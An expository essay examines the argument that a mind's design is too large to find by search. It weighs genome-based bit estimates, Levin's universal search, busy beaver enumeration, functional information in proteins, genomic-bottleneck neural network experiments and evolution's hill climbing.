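# Can intelligence be found by search? The argument from the size of the design space

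## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

The argument from the size of the design space is that nobody can build an intelligent machine from scratch. According to the argument, the program behind a mind takes millions of yes-or-no choices to write down, so there are far too many possible programs of that length to search, and biological evolution found a working one only by using resources that no engineer can match. Eric Baum, a physicist turned computer scientist, supplied most of the parts in *What is Thought?* (2004). Stephen Hsu, also a physicist, took up the argument in 2008 and has restated it since.

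Both men think machine intelligence is possible, but they think engineers will fail if they start from scratch. They expect engineers to succeed by using what evolution has already found, either by imitating the brain or by drawing on the concepts that people already have.

### Bits, designs and blind search

A *bit* is one yes-or-no choice, such as whether a light switch is on or off. A setting of a panel of ten switches takes ten bits to specify, and since each switch doubles the number of settings, the panel has 2^10, or 1,024, of them. In general, a design that takes n bits to specify is one of 2^n possible designs. The *design space* is the set of all candidates of a given kind and size, such as the 1,024 settings of the panel or all stretches of DNA ten letters long. DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits and a ten-letter stretch takes 20, which makes 2^20, or about a million,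 possible stretches.

The number of bits needed to specify something depends on how it is described. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 take a million bits to write out in full, but the instruction "write 01 half a million times" specifies them in under 250 bits. The results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits. The *description length* of a thing, which mathematicians also call Kolmogorov complexity after Andrei Kolmogorov, is the number of bits in its shortest specification in some fixed language.

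*Brute-force search* means trying candidates one after another without using earlier results to choose the next. Suppose one setting of the panel opens a door and the others do nothing. No method is then better than trying the settings one by one, which takes 1,024 tries at worst and about half that on average. If each switch clicked when it reached its correct position, about ten flips would be enough.

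*Density* is the fraction of a design space that works. For the door it is 1 in 1,024. If a second setting also opened the door, the density would be 1 in 512.

### The four premises

Neither Baum nor Hsu numbers the steps, but their texts yield four premises:

1. A mind takes somewhere between 10^6 and 10^8 bits of specific design.
2. Of the 2^n candidate designs of that size, almost none work.
3. Anyone who lacks the knowledge that evolution accumulated must search for a working design.
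4. Evolution's own search cost more than engineers can afford.

The claim about size comes from the main thesis of Baum's book, that a mind is the running of an evolved program stored in the DNA rather than in the brain. Baum thinks the program must be very compact for what it does. A short program that handles many problems has to exploit real structure in the world, so it will tend to handle new ones too. On this account, children learn fast because their genes already limit them to possibilities that make sense. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes Baum's estimate that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long. Other ways of counting give a figure nearer two million, which is why the range in the first premise is so wide.

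Baum (2008) drew the consequences for engineers in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, a paper for a 2009 conference. He considered two ways to build a machine that understands, simulating evolution and writing the program by hand, and called both hopeless. Evolution ran through some 10^44 creatures, he wrote, and a simulation would also have to supply the real world that each of them dealt with. As for writing the program by hand, he took the problem to be NP-hard (a technical grade of difficulty) and thought the record of past attempts discouraging. He called Terry Winograd's SHRDLU a "particularly well crafted" project, yet a few years later Winograd wrote a book on why nobody could craft a program that understands. Baum also thought that the mind contains a large number of ingenious modules, each of which would take at least a doctoral dissertation to work out. The paper still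 proposes a way to build programs that understand, with people guiding an automatic search.

*Eric Baum* (Hsu, 2009) repeats a point Hsu had made the year before: most estimates of the computing power that AI needs deal with simulating a brain and leave out what it would take to evolve one. He thought a crude estimate for evolving a brain looked bleak, even if one extrapolated the historical growth of computing power far into the future. In his view, the best hope was to "cheat" and emulate the human brain as closely as possible. His 2015 Nautilus essay, *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, describes AI as a search over an "effectively infinite" landscape of programs, of which a "tiny subset" would behave intelligently. It argues that people see minds everywhere and conclude that minds are easy to make, much as islanders living among the debris of the Second World War might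 imagine that they could manufacture an aluminium propeller. The essay nevertheless looks forward to "vast machine intellects".

Both writers are more cautious than *Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online post that reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It conjectures that the difficulty of designing a general intelligence grows exponentially with the length of the program. Evolution would then have succeeded only by extraordinary luck, on one of the rare planets that have observers because it succeeded there. Like both writers, the post recommends reverse-engineering the brain.

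One reply to that post is relevant to the third premise. The commenter pointed out that brute force is the best possible method only when every candidate is equally likely to work and failures give no information about where the successes lie. Real problems are seldom like that. Even the second law of thermodynamics narrows the options, since it favours designs that economise on energy. "Must search" can therefore mean either a blind search or one guided by knowledge. An engineer who lacks evolution's knowledge can still use physics, mathematics and the results of earlier failures to guide the search. Whether these are enough is a separate question, but the premise doesn't justify assuming that the engineer would need as many trials as brute force.

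### What blind search costs

Palermo quotes a passage in which Baum considers trying all programs in order of length. To reach a program of n bits, the search must first try all 2^(n−1) programs of n − 1 bits. For n = 100, that is 2^99, or about 6 × 10^29. The quotation gives 10^33, which is too high by a factor of more than a thousand. Including all the still shorter programs only brings the total to about 1.3 × 10^30. The error doesn't affect the argument, because a factor of a thousand corresponds to only about ten bits of program length.

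For 80 million bits, the number of candidates is 2^80,000,000, which has about 24 million digits. Printing it at 3,000 digits a page would take about 8,000 pages. At the low end of the range, a million bits, the number still has about 300,000 digits, so for blind search it hardly matters which estimate of the mind's size is right.

Baum compared this with a rough count of evolution's trials, 10^35 creatures (about 2^116) on the way to human beings. He concluded that so many trials might allow a blind search to find strings of 100 bits but not much longer ones, and certainly not human DNA. His later figure of 10^44 creatures (about 2^146) is a billion times larger, which would lengthen the strings the search could find by about thirty bits.

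In *Information content of human intelligence and life*, the mathematician Warren D. Smith (2006) worked out a more generous limit by asking how complicated the first living thing could have been if chance alone put it together. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms. If each tried a new configuration every nanosecond for a billion years, which is far faster than chemistry usually goes, they would try about 3 × 10^75 configurations, or roughly 2^250. Chance would then have been unlikely to produce anything that takes much more than 250 bits to describe. Using all the atoms in the observable universe, and its whole age, raises the limit to 360 bits.

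Smith called this "an immense paradox", because the smallest bacterial genome he listed has more than a million bits. The usual explanation, which he did not find fully satisfactory, is that the earliest life was much simpler and that its better-adapted descendants wiped it out. He devised the bound for the origin of life, but it holds for any search that tries candidates blindly.

Evolution could not have completed a blind search of 80-million-bit programs any more than an engineer could, so the number of possible programs, which has 24 million digits, cannot be what distinguishes the two. Palermo's quotations show that Baum saw this. He imagined an algorithm that finds the best n-bit program after examining only n^4 candidates. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10^31 candidates, which Baum rounded up to 10^32, and evolution may well have gone through that many creatures. Baum did not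 provide such an algorithm. His calculation only indicates how slowly the number of candidates examined would have to grow with program length for evolution to have had a chance.

Hsu must therefore have been speaking loosely when he wrote in Nautilus that nature solved the problem "by brute force". He went on to describe a huge computation by "trillions of evolving agents", and creatures that inherit what worked for their parents are not trying candidates blindly. The argument depends on the fourth premise, that evolution's search took far less computation than brute force would have, but still too much for anyone to repeat.

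### Levin's universal search

One version of blind search has a mathematical guarantee. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin noticed that a construction like the one Kolmogorov used to measure information gives, for any search problem, an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor. A search problem here is one where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check, like a jigsaw puzzle.

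The method runs all possible programs side by side and divides the computing time among them according to length. Each additional bit halves a program's share. A program of ten bits gets 1/1,024 of the time, one of eleven bits gets 1/2,048, and so on. (The programs have to be in a code where none is the beginning of another, so that the shares add up to no more than the whole.) Whenever a program prints a candidate solution, the algorithm checks it. Sooner or later the best program for the job will have had enough time to finish. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give the bound as

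T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A(x)

Here x is the problem, T_A(x) is the time the best solver A would need on its own, ℓ(A) is the length of A's description in bits, and T_U(x) is the time the universal search needs. Checking the candidates adds a little more time.

The factor 2^ℓ(A) in the guarantee depends only on the length of the solver, so it stays the same however large or difficult the particular problem is. But it doubles with every bit added to the solver. If a solver would need one second, universal search needs up to 12 days when that solver is 20 bits long, 34 years when it is 30 bits long, and about 35,000 years when it is 40 bits long. The method is optimal up to a constant, but when the solver is millions of bits long, the constant is so large that the guarantee is of little practical use.

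Experience can shrink the exponent, though. Ray Solomonoff, another founder of this theory, observed that someone who has worked on earlier problems can describe a new solver more briefly, because they already have parts of it. Achille and Soatto build on this observation and prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that the past data and the solution share. Each bit of relevant knowledge can therefore halve the search time. If 20 of the 40 bits in the example come from experience, the limit falls from 35,000 years to 12 days.

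So the third premise has to be that engineers lack evolution's knowledge and cannot get enough of the missing bits from anywhere else. However, Achille and Soatto assume that a reliable check is available, a restriction they call "admittedly narrow". Anyone who searches for a mind needs a test that recognises one, and running it may take a lot of resources, as it did in evolution, where the test was the creature's life.

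Hsu raised a related difficulty in 2009. A description can be short but useless because it takes too long to run. The basic laws of physics fit on a sheet of paper, but no one designs a jet aircraft by computing from them. A mind has to be both compact and fast, and description length measures only compactness.

### How far enumeration has got

The busy beaver problem gives some idea of what exhaustive search can do in practice. It concerns Turing machines, the simplest standard model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape of 0s and 1s and follows a table of rules. Some of these machines eventually stop and others run for ever. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a machine with a given number of internal states can take before it stops, starting from a tape of zeros. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved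 that the answer for five states is 47,176,870, which required accounting for every five-state machine.

A five-state table has ten entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each entry can take 21 forms. Twenty of them write one of two symbols, move in one of two directions and go to one of five states, and the other stops the machine. There are therefore 21^10 = 16,679,880,978,201 possible machines, so specifying one takes about 44 bits.

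Even at 44 bits, the collaboration avoided checking the machines one at a time by filling in each table only when the running machine needed a new entry. If the first rule moves the head to the right and leaves the machine in the same state, the head keeps moving right forever and no other rule is used, so one check covers 21^9 machines, about 794 billion. The collaboration also skipped machines that differ only in the names of their states. This left 181,385,789 to examine, or a little over 27 bits. Verifying them all in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, at first took about 13 hours on an ordinary laptop and later about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. The project took two years and ended in July 2024, according to *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025). In 1990, the computer scientist Allen Brady had predicted that nobody would ever prove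 the result.

With six states there are 25^12 machines, or nearly 56 bits' worth. Blanchard and colleagues put the number left after pruning at about 33 billion, of which some 1,214 were still undecided in September 2025. The number of machines is only part of the obstacle. Deciding whether one of the undecided machines, Antihydra, ever stops would require settling a conjecture that resembles a notoriously hard problem in number theory. Enumeration can go further where checking is trivial. A computer that tested 10^18 candidates a second would get through about 2^85 in a year, or 85 bits' worth. One a thousand times faster would reach about 95 bits, still far short of a million.

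Pruning cut the work by a factor of about 92,000, which was possible because one failure was informative about billions of other candidates.

### Why the size of the space is not the cost

All these estimates of the search required assume that only one candidate works, or hardly any. A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* objected that an engineer can use any program that works and doesn't need the shortest one. The expected length of a random search depends on the proportion of designs that work.

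The calculation is short. Let d be the density, and let each trial pick a candidate at random. The searcher always makes at least one trial. With probability d it succeeds, and with probability 1 − d the searcher is back at the start. If E is the expected number of trials, then E = 1 + (1 − d)E, and so

E = 1/d

The size of the space does not affect how many tries a random search needs, as long as the density of solutions stays the same. If 90 switches connected to nothing are added to the panel of ten, the panel has 2^100 settings, more than 10^30, but 2^90 of them open the door. The density is still 1 in 1,024, so a person who flips switches at random will still need about 1,024 tries.

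Smith cites a real case, an experiment in which Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made random proteins 80 units long and found that about 1 in 10^11 could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Each unit is one of 20 amino acids, so there are 20^80 such proteins, or about 346 bits' worth. Smith's atoms, trying one each nanosecond for a billion years, would not test them all. Yet about 10^11 random picks, equivalent to 37 bits, are enough to find one that binds ATP. This result covers a single function of a single kind of molecule, and Smith called it a "rather dramatic extrapolation" to assume the same density for others.

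The expected number of random trials needed to find a mind is 1/density, where density is the fraction of designs that work. It does not depend on the size of the space, or therefore on the number of bits in the design. The density has to come from the second premise, which would have to be badly wrong for blind search to be feasible. For Baum's 10^35 trials to be enough, at least one design in 10^35 would have to work. The requirements on a design could then amount to no more than about 116 bits, even if the design contained many millions of bits.

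## How many bits of design a brain takes

The first premise is that the design of a mind takes between a million and a hundred million bits. Such estimates start from the human genome because it is the only specification that has ever produced a human mind, and its length is easy to count. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, which at two bits a letter makes 6.2 billion bits. Each cell carries two copies, one from each parent, so *How Much Information is in DNA?* (Dynomight, 2025) gives a total of about 12 billion bits, or 1.5 gigabytes. But the two copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information and most writers count only one.

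The estimates can only get from billions of bits to millions by leaving something out, which may be repetition, DNA that does nothing, details that don't affect how a protein works, or everything humans share with chimpanzees.

### Compressing the genome

Repeated sequences make up 50 to 60% of human DNA. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that lossless compression, which allows a file to be restored exactly, would shrink the genome from 800 million bytes to about 50 million. According to Gizmodo's *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, he estimated that about half of that describes the brain. He took the resulting 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, to be about a million lines of code.

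The sixteenfold compression looks far too high. According to Dynomight, the best methods save about 25% on a single copy of the genome, which would reduce Kurzweil's figure only to about 600 million bytes. Some programs save more than 99%, but they store only the places where one person differs from a reference genome, and they don't count the size of the reference. That is sensible for storing many people's genomes, but it is the wrong way to measure the design of a brain because it leaves out nearly everything that all human brains have in common.

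A figure as low as Kurzweil's could still be right because much of the genome may do nothing, and lossless compression has to preserve the useless parts too. Dynomight prefers to count the shortest DNA that could still grow into a person with the same appearance and abilities, and guesses that between 75 and 98% of the DNA could be removed. That would leave between 240 million and 3 billion of the 12 billion bits. (The essay's own range, 60 to 750 megabytes, is twice as large because it counts the two bits per letter a second time.) Nobody can do much better than guess, because biologists don't yet know what much of the DNA does.

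### Counting proteins

Baum based his estimate on the number of human proteins. Smith repeated the calculation in 2006 with newer figures and showed the steps. Each link in a protein's chain is one of 20 amino acids, so specifying it takes log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. A chain of 300 links, which he took as the average, takes 1,297 bits. The 23,341 human genes then on record come to 30 million bits, if each codes for one protein. He doubled this to allow for the DNA that controls when and where cells make each protein, and got 60 million. With about 31,000 genes, the same calculation would give Baum's 80 million. The doubling is a guess, which Smith calls a "fudge factor", and the calculation doesn't subtract the information needed for other parts of the body, such as the liver or the bones.

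Baum noticed that it also overcounts because a cell can use any chain of amino acids that does the job, rather than one exact chain. Biologists can test how many chains will do a given job, at least for simple jobs.

Baum used the experiment on ATP. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, started from six trillion random proteins, each 80 amino acids long. They attached each protein to the RNA molecule that encoded it, so they could copy the ones that worked. Brem (2001) describes the selection in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*. The experimenters exposed the mixture to a column carrying ATP, kept what stuck, copied it and repeated the process. After eight rounds, 6.2% of the mixture bound to the column. After a further phase of mutation and selection, 34% did. This produced four new ATP-binding proteins that appeared unrelated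 to one another or to any known biological protein. The one that bound ATP most tightly bound similar molecules at least a thousand times more weakly.

Keefe and Szostak estimated that 1 in 10^11 proteins binds ATP. At that density, about 10^93 of the 10^104 possible proteins of this length should bind it. Specifying one of these binders exactly takes 346 bits. The requirement to bind ATP accounts for only 37 of those bits, and the other 309 distinguish that protein from all the other binders.

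*Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007) has a name for the smaller number, *functional information*. If F is the fraction of all candidates that perform a function at least as well as required, then the functional information is

I = −log₂ F

F is the density, which determines the number of random trials. Functional information, rather than the spelled-out length, is therefore the right count for an argument about search.

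The figure of 1 in 10^11 may overstate how common working proteins are. Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP, so 10^11 proteins without RNA might not include one that works. And four successes among six trillion, without correcting for binders that the procedure missed, would be only 1 in 1.5 trillion. But such errors barely change the number of bits, which depends on the logarithm of the density. A density fifteen times lower adds only about four bits. It matters more that ATP binding is a simple task. Proteins that have to speed up one particular reaction, or switch on and off at the right moment, could be much rarer. Szostak later said that "getting function from randomness is hard" in *Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

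If 37 bits is typical, the 23,341 proteins take about 850,000 bits, and doubling for regulation gives 1.7 million. (Baum's own figure was more than four times larger, which Smith attributes to an arithmetic error.) So specifying the same proteins takes 60 million bits by sequence or 1.7 million by function. A blind search would have to find all 1.7 million bits together only if every part had to be right at once. If each protein could be found and tested separately, the trials would add up instead of multiplying, and 23,341 searches of 10^11 trials each would total only about 2 × 10^15 trials.

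### Counting chemical interactions

Smith also made his own estimate. He treated development as a pipeline that carries information from the DNA to the finished person, and reasoned that its narrowest point gives the tightest limit. He thought that point was the *proteome*, by which he meant the network of proteins and other chemicals that interact inside a cell. He therefore needed to estimate how many bits it takes to write down the equations that govern this network.

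The simpler version has 33,000 chemicals, 23,000 of them proteins. Smith assumed that two other chemicals directly affect each one, that 48 bits are enough for the strengths of its interactions, and that five more give its starting concentration. He got a total of 2.4 million bits, though applying his wiring formula to all 33,000 chemicals would give 2.7 million. The other version also counts the fragments that cells cut from the RNA copies of genes, about 16.6 per gene, because they may help regulate the cell. This raises the number of chemicals to 414,800 and the total to 32.4 million bits.

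He believed each figure was right to within a factor of three. The figures depend heavily on his guesses that two influences per chemical are typical and that a cell tolerates errors of about 11% in the strength of those influences. He had some evidence that cells tolerate large disturbances. He described his treatment of the wiring as crude.

### Subtracting the chimpanzee

The smallest estimates come from asking what humans have that other animals lack. Smith took chimpanzees as his example of an unintelligent animal. Since human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98% alike, he divided his totals by 50 and got a "blueprint" for human intelligence of 6 or 81 kilobytes (roughly 48,000 or 650,000 bits). He was surprised at how small this was, and compared it with the sizes of some computer programs. One of them, an attempt at AI by Baum and Igor Durdanovic called Hayek, took up 75 kilobytes, which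 is within Smith's range, but it failed to learn to solve Rubik's cube, so the size of a program doesn't show whether it has the right design.

The physicist Michael Nielsen made the same comparison in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his online textbook on neural networks, and arrived at 125 million bits. He counted two bits for each of the roughly 125 million letters at which the two genomes differ, and assumed "for the sake of argument" that half of the difference concerned the brain. He calculated that this is about as much information as 25 million words of English, or thirty King James Bibles. He thought it might be too much for any one person ever to understand, but that a group of specialists perhaps could.

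Smith also tried counting changes in DNA letters. He started with 35 million single-letter changes and five million insertions and deletions, assumed that 98% of them did nothing, and allowed ten bits to describe each of the rest. That makes 8 million bits. He reduced this to as little as 2 million by counting only changes that arose on the human side after the two species split and that fall in the protein-coding parts of genes. Estimates of what is supposed to be the same difference therefore range from 48,000 to 125 million bits.

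None of these is an estimate of what it takes to make a mind from scratch. Nielsen says chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers in their own right, although he guessed that the most interesting principles of human thought lie in the part they lack. An engineer starting from scratch would have no chimpanzee brain to build on, so the first premise has to rely on the figures for the whole design.

| Who | What the estimate covers | Bits | Assumption that drives it |
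|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | One copy of the genome | 6.2 billion | Every letter matters |
| Dynomight | Shortest DNA for the same person, both copies | 240 million to 3 billion | 75 to 98% of the DNA is dispensable |
| Kurzweil | The brain's share of the genome | 200 million | Sixteenfold compression, and half for the brain |
| Nielsen | Human brain less chimpanzee brain | 125 million | Half of the differing letters concern the brain |
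| Baum | Proteins of the whole body, spelled out | 80 million | The exact sequences matter |
| Smith | The same, with fewer genes | 60 million | The exact sequences matter |
| Smith | Chemical network, with gene fragments | 32.4 million | The fragments help to regulate the cell |
| Smith | Chemical network, without them | 2.4 million | The fragments can be ignored |
| Smith, after Baum | Proteins specified by function | 1.7 million | Every function is as easy as binding ATP |
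| Smith | Human DNA less chimpanzee DNA | 2 to 8 million | 98% of the differences do nothing |
| Smith | Human network less chimpanzee network | 48,000 or 650,000 | 2% of the network makes the difference |

These numbers are best read as upper limits. If a genome of a given length can produce a mind, then a mind takes no more than that, but it might take much less. Human DNA also specifies the rest of the body, and there may be simpler minds than ours that evolution never produced. The first premise needs a lower limit, because a design is only shown to be hard to find if no much shorter one would work, and the genome can't provide that limit. In a companion paper, Smith gave a very short program that meets his mathematical definition of intelligence, although it would take an enormous time to do anything interesting. So the lower limit would have to apply to minds that also run at a useful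 speed, and nobody has established one.

### Whether the genome limits the design

Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes Kurzweil as concluding from his calculation that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears", because its design is in the genome. The biologist P. Z. Myers, in the article that Gizmodo carried, called the premise that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". He wrote that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and conditional logic that makes cells respond to a complex environment. The brain takes shape during development as cells interact, and biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions.

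Part of this dispute was about Kurzweil's forecast that people will understand the brain within a few decades. In a second article, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), Myers granted that Kurzweil was now clear that decoding the genome would not yield the information needed. But he objected that Kurzweil had not explained how anyone would reverse-engineer the brain, had not measured how much neuroscientists already know, and treated "exponential" as a magic word. These are good objections to the forecast, but they leave open whether the length of the genome limits the amount of design in the brain.

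Myers's point about development does bear on that, because DNA needs a cell to read it, and usually an egg and a womb as well. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues that "genomic encoding" is a metaphor, since a gene yields a particular protein only if its surroundings supply the right developmental resources. The same worry applies to description length, which depends on the language used. One could build a computer that plays Tetris whenever it receives an empty file, and then say that Tetris takes no bits. Much of the brain's design may likewise be in whatever reads the DNA, in which case the bit counts would not include it.

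Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, answers this objection with an example from the video game Minecraft, which builds each world from a number called a seed. The worlds are far more elaborate than the seeds. But someone who wants a particular arrangement of blocks at a particular spot, where the arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, would have to try about 2^100 seeds to get it. The program that turns seeds into worlds is complicated, yet it doesn't make the wanted arrangement any more likely than the unwanted ones. Similarly, protein folding is very hard to compute, but random DNA gives random proteins, which fold into something useless.

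His biological example is a circuit that makes the body use less energy to keep warm when it is short of food. The circuit depends on a connection between two small groups of neurons in different parts of the brain. Nothing in the chemistry of proteins favours this connection over countless similar ones that would do harm, such as one that gave hungry people goosebumps. The DNA must therefore specify it, and with about 25,000 genes for the entire body, it can specify only a limited number of such connections.

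The reply works as long as the decoder is general-purpose, unlike the computer that plays Tetris on an empty file. The machinery that reads genes largely meets this condition. Bacteria that carry the gene for human insulin make human insulin, so the machinery can't have been built specifically for human designs. The genome also describes the proteins of that machinery, so the counts already include them. Parents do pass on some information outside the DNA, but the known mechanisms seem to carry little. The objection does show that the estimates hold for a design written in the language of cells. Running the same design on a computer would require a one-off description of the relevant chemistry, and nobody knows how large that would be.

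The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger, in his book *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021), argues that the only way to get from genome to brain is to go through the growth. He compares this to Rule 110, a simple program that updates a row of cells, each on or off, according to the state of each cell and its two neighbours. The rule gives a new state for each of the eight possible combinations, so it takes eight bits. Yet nobody knows a general way to find out what the row will look like after a million steps without working through them. If brains are like this, it would explain why nobody can work out a brain's wiring from its DNA. But growth would then take time and energy without adding bits to the design, just as Rule 110 still takes eight bits after a million steps. Hiesinger's argument is therefore a reason to expect that copying the genome's method would take a lot of computation, but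 it doesn't change the estimates in the table.

### The learner and what it learns

Byrnes also points out that learning differs from growth because it brings in useful information from outside. The code that trains a neural network is usually far shorter than the list of settings the network ends up with. Likewise, a brain has a way of learning at birth, and by adulthood it also contains what it has learned over decades.

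To put a number on the results, Smith began with experiments by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who asked people to guess words removed from a passage. They got 48% right if the passage was new to them, and 63% if they had read it before. Landauer concluded that the earlier reading had left about 0.4 bits per word in memory, or 1.2 bits for each second of reading. Smith thought the method flawed and the answer too low. His own rough figures were 5 bits a second and about 10^10 bits over a lifetime. At that rate, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day takes in 2.4 million bits in just over a week and 32.4 million in under four months. Even if his rate is ten times too high, a child would soon have learned more bits than most of the table's estimates for the genes.

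An engineer therefore has to design only the learner, which gets the rest from the world. How much that helps depends on how much of the genome's design goes into a general ability to learn and how much into special-purpose equipment, and Baum and Byrnes disagree about this. Baum thought most of it went into the equipment. In a passage that Palermo quotes, he says that people learning a language mostly "learn labels for complex computational modules", and that the modules themselves are much harder to build. Byrnes points out that none of our ancestors did rocket engineering, so whatever lets people learn it can't depend on assumptions about rockets. It has to rely on very general ones, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things, and he doesn't see how an algorithm with so little built in could be impossibly intricate. He accepts that the brain also has many special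 circuits, including one that determines which muscles contract when a person vomits, but an engineer can leave those out.

Nielsen describes an experiment that favours Byrnes. In 2000 a team led by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That part developed a less orderly version of the orientation map found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could use it to respond to flashes of light. This suggests that one part of the cortex can learn to do another's job, though the tests covered only the crudest aspects of sight. Other evidence favours Baum. All human societies share certain behaviours, including much of the structure of language, and the same regions of the brain control many behaviours in everyone. Nielsen answers that the different regions might still have grown from common principles,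 which is possible but unproven. I think the evidence suggests that designing a learner takes fewer bits than designing a whole brain, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

### Generating a network from a small genome

Researchers can directly study the difference in size between a design and the network it produces. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) begins with a worm that has 302 neurons. A full list of its connections takes at most about 90,000 bits, and its genome could hold 200 million bits. The connections of the human cortex would need at least 10^15 bits, perhaps a million times more than the human genome can hold. Human genes must therefore contain rules for wiring. A short rule, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", can specify a grid of any size. The team wanted to know whether short rules could also specify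 a network that does something useful before it has any experience.

The team used two artificial neural networks. The large one performs the task, and the small one stands in for the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of 0s and 1s. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network. The team trained the large network for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. For recognising handwritten digits, they did this 500 times.

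The digit network had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and full training brought it to 98% accuracy. A genome of 1,973 numbers, 322 times smaller than the network, produced a network that got 94% right with no further training. A genome of 613 numbers, 1,038 times smaller, produced one that got 79% right, where guessing would get 10%. Shuffling the generated connections reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the accuracy depended on the pattern of the connections. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a 92-fold compression gave 76%, against 89% after full training. The most compression was possible on BeamRider, a video game. Its network had 3.3 million numbers, and networks generated from fewer than a thousand, a compression of about 3,500-fold, played almost perfectly from the start.

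A simulated running cheetah was harder, and the team's main result used a compression of only 4.9. Ordinary training often led the cheetah to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. With compressed networks, it ran normally. When the team raised gravity by half, these networks adapted faster than uncompressed ones, which first had to unlearn the tumbling and sliding. But compression did not always produce knowledge that carried over to new tasks. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes, whereas one trained on the colour photographs helped with house numbers.

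These results make it implausible that a network needs as many bits of design as it has connections. They don't show that a short design is easy to find, because the team found theirs by repeatedly training the full-sized network. The team also used gradient descent, which calculates what small changes to a network will reduce its errors, and they call their procedure "biologically unrealistic".

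In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, Alexei Koulakov, one of the team, says that the cortex can hold about 280 terabytes, which would imply a 400,000-fold compression that technology can't yet match. That is over a hundred times the compression BeamRider allowed. The comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because 280 terabytes is the capacity of the cortex, and the genome doesn't have to supply what a person learns later.

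*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes one later version in which the small network generates a range of probable strengths for each connection, and the actual strength is drawn at random from that range. This version does better than the one with fixed strengths at high compression, particularly in larger networks.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to memory. One task was to determine whether the last few digits in a stream of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s, for every length up to a limit that rose during training. They trained one module of 20 to 80 neurons on the easiest case, then added identical copies for the harder ones, much as evolution reuses duplicated genes. The links between modules could not be copied, so a small network with three layers of 16 neurons generated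 them. With modules of 80 neurons and a limit of 40 digits, direct training would have to set about 243,000 of these links. The small network's size hardly changed as the limit rose. With small modules, this method saved much less, but the generated links withstood random disturbance better than directly trained ones.

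## How evolution found working designs without trying them all

Baum's estimate of 10^35 creatures on the way to humans is over 2,000 times the number of candidates that his hypothetical n^4 method would have to examine. Smith estimated the number of organisms in Earth's history at between 2.8 × 10^42 and 3.6 × 10^44. Including viruses, which he left out, would multiply the total by between 16 and 251. Baum's later figure of 10^44 comes from Smith, so it includes the trees and bacteria that were never part of the human line.

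The fourth power was only an example. With 10^35 trials, evolution could have completed a search for 80 million bits if the number of trials needed grew as n^4.4, and with 10^44 trials, if it grew as n^5.5. It could not have completed the search if that number doubled with every bit. Computer scientists generally call a method *polynomial* if the number of steps it needs grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, and *exponential* if that number is multiplied by a fixed factor with every added unit. A problem is intractable if every method for solving it is exponential.

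Palermo thinks it is plausible that the computation needed grows like n^4 for a method that only has to find a good program, not the best one. Evolution fits this description because there is no best organism for it to find. He notes that it is hard to say whether humans or ants are fitter, given that there are about 10^16 ants.

### Hill climbing

*Hill climbing* is a search that makes small changes to the current design and keeps those that improve it. The name comes from picturing the design space as terrain, called a *fitness landscape*. The image goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. Each design is a point, its height is how well it works, and neighbouring points differ by one small change. Natural selection climbs hills because mutation makes offspring slightly different from their parents, and the offspring that work better leave more descendants.

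Baum explained why this is so much more efficient than guessing. Rejecting a program of a million bits in a blind search shows only that this one program fails. Hill climbing compares two programs that differ in one place, so any difference in performance must come from that place. It can then keep or discard the change, "in the context of the whole solution", and move on to another. Computer scientists call this *credit assignment*.

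A popular argument against evolution doesn't account for this difference. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* describes the creationist version, in which evolution had to find one chain of 300 amino acids among 20^300. In *There's plenty of time for evolution*, Wilf and Ewens (2010) calculated how much difference it makes if selection keeps partial successes.

They replaced the genome with an unknown word of L letters from an alphabet of K. If a player has to guess the entire word at once, and starts afresh after every failure, the average number of rounds is K^L. In their alternative, the player learns after each round which letters are right, keeps those and guesses again only for the rest. The chance that a given letter is right within r rounds is 1 − (1 − 1/K)^r, and the chance that all of them are is that number to the power L. From this they obtained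 the average number of rounds, which for long words is very nearly

(ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2

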